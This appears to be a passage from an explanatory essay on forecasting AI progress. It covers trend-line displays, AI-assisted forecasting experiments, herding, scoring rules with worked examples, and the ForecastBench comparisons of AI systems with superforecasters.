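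Abeliuk and colleagues cite an experiment by Önkal and others with the opposite result, in which people discounted a forecast more when it was labeled as statistical than when it was attributed to a human expert. The subject of the forecast probably matters. People guessing a stranger's weight have little knowledge of their own to defend, and those predicting students' test scores saw the same nine facts that the model used. Forecasters of exchange rates or AI progress follow the news and have opinions, so they probably give a trend line a weight closer to SAGE's 14% than to 45% or 56%.

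### Assistants that discuss the question

A language model can offer a forecast and also answer questions about it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave each of 991 people one of three chatbots to use while forecasting six quantities for the end of December 2023. The first two chatbots were based on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told one to follow the habits of superforecasters and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third was a weaker model that they told not to forecast.

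Compared with the third group, average error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the deliberately bad one. The bad assistant's lead came from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people's forecasts were far too low, possibly because they confused computing power with Bitcoin's price, and the bad assistant pushed forecasts up by several orders of magnitude. Without that question, the good assistant cut error by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

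The bad assistant had a different effect on the pooled forecasts. The table leaves out the Bitcoin question and gives errors in units of the standard deviation of the third group's errors.

| Assistant | Average individual error | Error of the median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Does not forecast | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately bad | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The bad assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their median forecast. The increase in error depends on the researchers' decision, made after seeing the data, to exclude the Bitcoin question. With that question included, the bad assistant's group had the most accurate median. Still, according to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), Fügener and others also found that AI advice can improve individual accuracy while harming the wisdom of the crowd.

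*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute for the claim that AI now forecasts geopolitical events better than people do. If so, the person may be the weaker forecaster in a team that combines the two. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 78 people in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, forecast questions from the betting market Polymarket that closed between November 2025 and January 2026. On a Brier scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25, people without AI scored 14.7, the language models alone averaged 5.5, and the market scored 3.5.

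Ming sorted the people who had AI into three types by how they worked. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4, the nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, and the nine who reasoned back and forth with it scored 3.8. Ming describes this last group as matching or beating the market, although 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. She also sorted people after the fact, so a style may be common among good forecasters without improving their forecasts. The average for all 42 was about 13.6, barely better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone.

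The pilot is small, but it gives a reason to doubt that showing people a good forecast ensures they will use it well. The replicability paper also cites a large field experiment on retail demand, in which human input improved forecasts in stable conditions and over long periods, while automated forecasts did best in uncertain conditions and over short periods. AI questions often combine long periods with high uncertainty, so the result favors human input in one respect and automated forecasts in the other.

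### What a shared line does to a crowd

When a tournament pools forecasts, individual errors mostly cancel, but shared errors remain. A trend line reduces both kinds of error in each person's forecast, but adds its own error to everyone's. The pooled forecast therefore improves only if the line reduces a shared bias by more than the error it adds.

Suppose 100 forecasters each have a typical error of one doubling, and the trend line has a typical error of half a doubling, with all these errors independent. Each forecaster gives the line a weight of 0.45, as in Logg and colleagues' experiment. The table shows typical errors in doublings for a crowd with no shared bias and for one that forecasts 0.8 doublings too low, about the gap between the expert panel's median and the trend forecast for METR's record.

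| Crowd | One person, no line | One person, with line | Pool, no line | Pool, with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 doublings too low | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Individual forecasts become more accurate in both cases, but the unbiased pool's error more than doubles, while the biased pool's error falls by more than a third. Whether to show the line on AI questions therefore depends largely on whether forecasters share a tendency to predict too little change. They mostly have on AI test scores, but they predicted too much change on hydrogen and carbon capture.

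A default display also saves effort. Forecasters who answer dozens of questions seldom have time to find and plot the data for each one. A chart with labelled units would probably have prevented some of the wild answers to the Bitcoin question. Benjamin and colleagues found that including model forecasts in the pool protected its accuracy when they removed some of the people. That helps a tournament with many questions and few forecasters, although a formula can add model forecasts to the pool without showing anyone the trend line.

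The main objection is herding, in which people copy a common source and stop adding information of their own. Pooling *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* reduces error as much as pooling

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of three older language models on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. He gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figure comes from other research, and on yes-or-no questions a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

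Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but he could explain this by both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so the result doesn't rule out herding.

Another objection is that whoever draws the trend line chooses the window of data it is fitted to. Suppose a forecaster privately estimates that METR's 80% time horizon will be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The table shows what that forecaster would report after seeing each of three trends, all starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April.

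| Data used | Trend forecast | Her report, 14% weight | Her report, 45% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 3.7 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 3.7 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Since 2024 | 10.9 hours | 4.0 hours | 5.7 hours |

When forecasters give the trend line the lower weight, neither the choice of window nor the display has much effect. If they give it enough weight to correct their bias, the organiser's choice of window can move the result by more than two hours.

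The data behind the line can also be wrong or old. Benjamin and colleagues found that bad data caused most of their poor model forecasts and were harder to fix than the models. Some sources, such as the OECD, changed past values when they published new ones. The team tried to cover as many questions as possible, but later thought it should have covered fewer and checked them better. The AI Digest's survey had similar trouble with a much simpler display, showing respondents an outdated revenue figure. METR's correction in March 2026 would also have made a chart drawn in January outdated.

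Removing trend lines wouldn't make forecasters independent, because they can still share other anchors. Metaculus, for example, publishes a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, which forecasters can read before answering.

### Four designs

The simplest display is a chart of past values with no statistical forecast for people to copy. The organiser still chooses where the chart starts and which scale it uses, and people who extend a steep series by eye tend to flatten the trend. In the 2019 competition, people who saw charts did no better than a separate group who did not, although the two groups used different platforms.

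A trend line with a range adds the missing forecast. On the METR question, it would show 6 hours, with a range of 3.4 to 10.7. The panel's figure of 3.4 hours is at the bottom of that range, so a forecaster who gave that number could see that it was unusual but not impossible. Without the range, the model would look more certain than it is.

The third design shows a slowdown scenario beside the trend, for instance 3 hours if growth is half as fast. It makes the forecaster consider how likely each scenario is, and it keeps a single line from looking like the official answer. But the organiser has to invent the slowdown, and a forecaster who doesn't want to think about probabilities can pick a number between the two. None of the experiments above tested this design.

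In the fourth design, the forecaster enters a forecast before seeing the trend and may then revise it. This preserves her independent view, so the organiser can average the first forecasts with the trend by formula without counting the trend twice. The organiser can also see how much weight each person gave the trend, which Abeliuk and colleagues had to infer. This design takes more time, and people who have committed to a number may be reluctant to change it. However, Logg and colleagues' participants were willing to move almost halfway toward the advice they received on a question they knew little about.

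On present evidence, the fourth design is the best default for questions with a current and well-measured series. It lets individuals benefit from the trend while preserving the forecasts that a pool needs. The organiser could also vary the window, showing each of the three trends in the table above to a third of the forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites an experiment in which language-model agents avoided herding when each received different evidence. Errors from the choice of window would also partly cancel in the pool, as long as the three trends were not all wrong in the same direction.

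Teaching people to use the line may matter more than its design. In the 2019 competition, some SAGE participants took a half-hour course on probability and on how far to trust models, while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group's later forecasts were more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, several times the difference between seeing and not seeing the model. The course covered much more than model forecasts, so only part of that gain can come from using those forecasts better.

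### A test on AI questions

None of these experiments was designed to test a trend display on questions about AI capabilities. The closest evidence is one question in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial, about how many AI papers would appear on a preprint server in December 2023. The good assistant's forecast was 55% too low, yet its users' average error was less than half that of the group whose chatbot did not forecast. But this is a single question about publishing, and the users had a chatbot instead of a chart.

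A proper test would randomly assign people to the four designs above. Everyone would see the same question text and the latest value with its date. For people who see a trend, the organisers would also randomise whether it uses the whole record or only the last two years, to measure how much the choice of window changes forecasts.

The questions should ask for numbers that will be known within six months. About half could cover AI capabilities, such as time horizons and test scores, and the rest could cover computing power, company revenue, and the cost or use of other technologies. Some series should be growing slowly or close to a ceiling. If a test used only fast-growing series and they kept growing, the results would favour the trend line and would not show the harm it does when growth stops.

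Each person would give a median and a range. The continuous ranked probability score suits these forecasts because it equals the size of the error when someone gives a single number, and otherwise also penalises ranges that are too narrow or too wide. Measuring errors in doublings, or in log odds for percentages, would stop a few fast-growing series from dominating the results. The organisers should score individual forecasts and each group's pooled forecast separately, and decide beforehand to use the pooled score to choose which display a tournament adopts.

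The test needs many questions as well as many people. Suppose the trend line moves the pooled forecast by 0.11 doublings, as a 14% weight does on the METR question, and that this shift is towards the outcome 70% of the time. Suppose also that individual forecasts have a standard deviation of one doubling. With 400 people in each group answering every question, the organisers would need about 70 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. With 100 people in each group, they would need about 160.

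Those counts hold only if the questions are independent, but one advance in AI can move many series at once. It would be safer to release 100 questions in four batches over a year and have 1,600 people answer all of them. Experts and superforecasters are too scarce to split four ways, so a separate panel of about 100 could all use the fourth design. Each person's first forecast would be the baseline for their second. This removes the chance differences between groups, and about 40 independent questions would be enough to detect the same gain.

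## Checking whether the combined forecast beat its parts

Tournament organizers can test different displays on hundreds of people, but a forecaster working alone can only compare her own forecasts with each other, and only if she saved each one before she knew the outcome.

### What to record

For each question she needs:

- the trend forecast exactly as the rule produced it, with the window and the last data point it used
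- her own forecast, from before she saw the trend
- the combination, with its formula and weights
- the reason for every change, including its cause and expected size
- the date of each entry

The forecaster should save whole distributions, or at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, because a median can't show that a range was too narrow. She should also record the date of each forecast, because later news can make a forecast more accurate even if the method is no better. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared prediction-market prices taken about ten days apart on the same 3,175 questions, and the later prices had a 9% lower error score.

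### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, let *f* be the forecast probability and *o* the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The Brier score is

(*f* − *o*)²

The logarithmic score uses only *p*, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−ln *p*

For a continuous quantity, *p* is the height of the probability density at the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the outcome *y*:

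∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be *x* or less, and the bracket equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score for the question "will it be *x* or less?", added up over every possible *x*. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

All three are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score because it rewards exaggeration. The same forecaster expects a difference of 0.42 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

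Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds ran into this problem in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* with their Brier Index, which is (1 − √average Brier score) × 100. They first called the index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim, because on a single question it depends only on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. With ten independent questions, the forecast that maximizes the expected index is already very close to the forecaster's true belief.

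The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on confident mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the Mathematical Olympiad result that later happened, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.95 and 0.84, but their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.8 and 2.5. Anyone who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, and her average stays infinite however well she forecasts afterward.

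### One question scored by hand

Suppose METR's record 80% time horizon can end the year at only five values, each double the one before. The probabilities and outcomes here are invented. The trend forecast is narrow, the human forecast is wider and centered lower, and the mixture weights them equally.

| Record at year's end | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
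| Trend | 1% | 9% | 80% | 9% | 1% |
| Human | 15% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Mixture | 8% | 24.5% | 52.5% | 12% | 3% |

The trend's probabilities of a record at or below 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 hours were 1%, 10%, 90% and 99%. If the record ends at 12 hours, a perfect forecast would have had 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The squared gaps are 0.0001, 0.01, 0.81 and 0.0001. Each step is one doubling wide, so the CRPS is the sum of the squared gaps, 0.82 doublings. The Brier score in the next table is for whether the record reaches at least 6 hours.

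| Invented outcome | Score | Trend | Human | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Brier | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| | Logarithmic | 2.41 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| | CRPS | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 6 hours | Brier | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| | Logarithmic | 0.22 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| | CRPS | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 12 hours | Brier | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| | Logarithmic | 2.41 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| | CRPS | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
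| Average | Brier | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| | Logarithmic | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| | CRPS | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The mixture has the best average on every scoring rule, though it barely beats the human forecast on the logarithmic score. It is never the best forecast for any single outcome, but it has the best average because the trend and human forecasts are badly wrong on different outcomes. If the record had ended at 6 hours all three times, the trend forecast would have had the best average by a wide margin.

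As with averages of single numbers, the mixture can't score worse than the average score of its parts, so it has to be compared with the better part.

For an outcome of 12 hours, the scoring rules rank different forecasts first. The human forecast has the best logarithmic score because it assigned 15% to exactly 12 hours, while the trend assigned 9%. The trend has the best CRPS because most of its probability was only one step from 12 hours.

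### Hours or doublings

The same forecasts can also be scored in hours. The four steps are then 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 hours wide, and each squared gap counts in proportion to the width of its step. For the 12-hour outcome, the CRPS is 4.89 for the trend, 4.81 for the human and 4.67 for the mixture. The trend scored best in doublings but scores worst in hours, because its one large error is in the step from 6 to 12 hours, which now counts twice as much as the step from 3 to 6.

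When the questions span several years, the latest ones dominate a comparison scored in hours, as the latest few models dominated the S-curve fitted to METR's series. Scores in hours and in log hours are both proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. But she should choose the scale before the outcome is known, so that she can't pick the one that favours the forecast she prefers.

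The logarithmic score removes the need to choose between hours and doublings. Converting a continuous forecast from one to the other changes everyone's score on a question by the same amount, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same.

### Twenty questions that depend on the same releases

Suppose a forecaster has twenty AI questions due in December, on topics such as time horizons, coding tests and revenue, and her combined forecast is lower than the trend on all of them. If one company releases an unusually strong model in November, the trend will probably be more accurate on most of the questions, but because one release caused this, it is closer to one result than to twenty.

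The formula used earlier for forecasters who share errors, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), also gives the number of independent questions that a set of correlated questions is equivalent to. Here *n* is the number of questions in the set, and *ρ* is the average correlation between their score differences, where each difference is the blend's score minus the trend's. The table shows the result for each set.

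| Correlation | 20 questions are worth | 100 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Suppose the blend's true advantage is half the standard deviation of these differences. With twenty independent questions, that advantage would be 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is enough to notice. If the differences had a pairwise correlation *ρ* of 0.5, it would be only 0.7 standard errors from zero, which is indistinguishable from luck. Adding questions about the same releases hardly helps, because the whole set can never be equivalent to more than 1/*ρ* independent questions. Spreading the twenty questions over four quarterly batches of five would make them equivalent to about 6.7 independent questions at the same correlation, if each quarter's surprises are unrelated to the last quarter's.

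The correlations here are guesses, and the right value for AI questions is unknown. Correlation also affects large benchmarks. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI systems with people on 498 scored forecasts, but 422 of these came from just over 100 questions, each asked for four different dates. Kučinskas and colleagues reply that ForecastBench covers so many subjects that it effectively contains many independent questions. That is reasonable for a benchmark that mixes riots, share prices and swimming records, but a set of questions that are all about AI lacks that variety.

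### Beating a price that everyone was given

ForecastBench also shows how to test a forecast against a baseline the forecaster already had. Half of its questions come from data series and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the leaderboard that allows any method, the prompt for a market question includes the market's price from about ten days before the forecast is due. A forecast on such a question therefore combines the price with whatever the entrant adds, and it should at least beat the price.

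Some entrants added almost nothing to the prices they saw. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus compared 527 entrants with the market price on market questions resolved by 11 August 2026. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better. Dominus describes this as the price the entrants "were shown", but the test used the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their prompt. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying that older price, though this count was not tested for significance. The Forecasting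 Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, told Dominus that the due-date price is the fair reference because entrants could use tools to look up a current price. That is a good reason to rank entrants by it, but the older price is the better test of whether they improved on what they were given.

The clearest evidence comes from the benchmark's own models, which answered the same questions with and without the price. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the combined forecast beat the models alone but not the price alone.

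Two entrants, an AI system from the company Cassi and the median of the superforecasters, beat the due-date price before any correction for multiple tests. Dominus calculates that chance alone would produce about two such results among the entrants not clearly worse than the market, but argues that these two deserve separate treatment because other people had named them beforehand. This argument is weak for Cassi, since the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard. It is stronger for the superforecasters, whom the researchers recruited in 2024 for their earlier record.

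On 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price. They had also seen the earlier price, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". This is some evidence that skilled people can improve a good forecast they have been shown. But the 95% interval for their advantage runs from 0.002 to 0.035, and all 57 questions come from one round.

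The original ForecastBench paper can't show whether the combined forecast beat its parts, because it scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the market's latest price. Anyone who copied the price would have scored well on those questions whether or not the market was right.

### A human baseline from 2024

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system and several others were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise about 41% of the time.

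Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. This is correct, and the institute itself says the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the superforecasters' questions. Bastani and colleagues estimated how hard every question was, then linked the two through models that had answered some of the same questions as each.

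From about halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question, according to Karger and colleagues. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also claims that they did not work in teams, an objection that is only partly right. Each question did have few forecasters, eight on average and sometimes only three, and they have not updated their forecasts since.

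A contest that keeps testing new human forecasts has produced similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but their lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 by spring 2026.

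The dispute also makes it hard to score forecasts about the benchmark. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues extended a straight line through the best models' Brier scores and projected parity for November 2026. A later version of the line gave March 2027, and switching from the Brier score to the Brier Index moved that to May without any new data. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in the expert panel's survey thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If the July announcement counts, all these forecasts were too late and the trend came closest. But an AI can be indistinguishable from the superforecasters without beating them, and one respondent had warned that with enough entrants, some AI would eventually pass the mark by chance. Question writers should state in advance how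 large and how certain the lead must be.

### Signs that a blend is failing

- The ranges are too narrow. Count how many outcomes fall inside the 80% ranges. Of 20 independent questions about 16 should, and 12 or fewer would happen only 3% of the time if the ranges were right. For yes-or-no questions, analysts often split the Brier score into calibration (whether events given 70% happen 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether events that happen got higher probabilities than those that don't). Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that the usual splits suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't transfer easily to mixed topics.
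- The errors are all on one side. Write each miss in doublings, with a plus or minus sign. Nine or more misses out of ten on the same side would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the questions were independent, so check whether a single model release caused most of them before correcting for a bias.
- The adjustments lose to the forecast they started from. Score each final forecast against the untouched rule run on the same day's data, and look at both the median and the average error, since the British manufacturers' upward changes improved one and worsened the other.
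- The yardstick has stopped measuring. Score an old forecast again and see whether its score moves. The superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index adds the average difficulty of all market questions before converting to its 0-to-100 scale, and Dominus found that this average had risen by 37%. For a measure like METR's, which becomes unreliable at long horizons, also compare the uncertainty of the reading with the gap between the forecasts. A reading that could be anywhere from 5 to 20 hours can't show whether a forecast of 6 or one of 12 was better.
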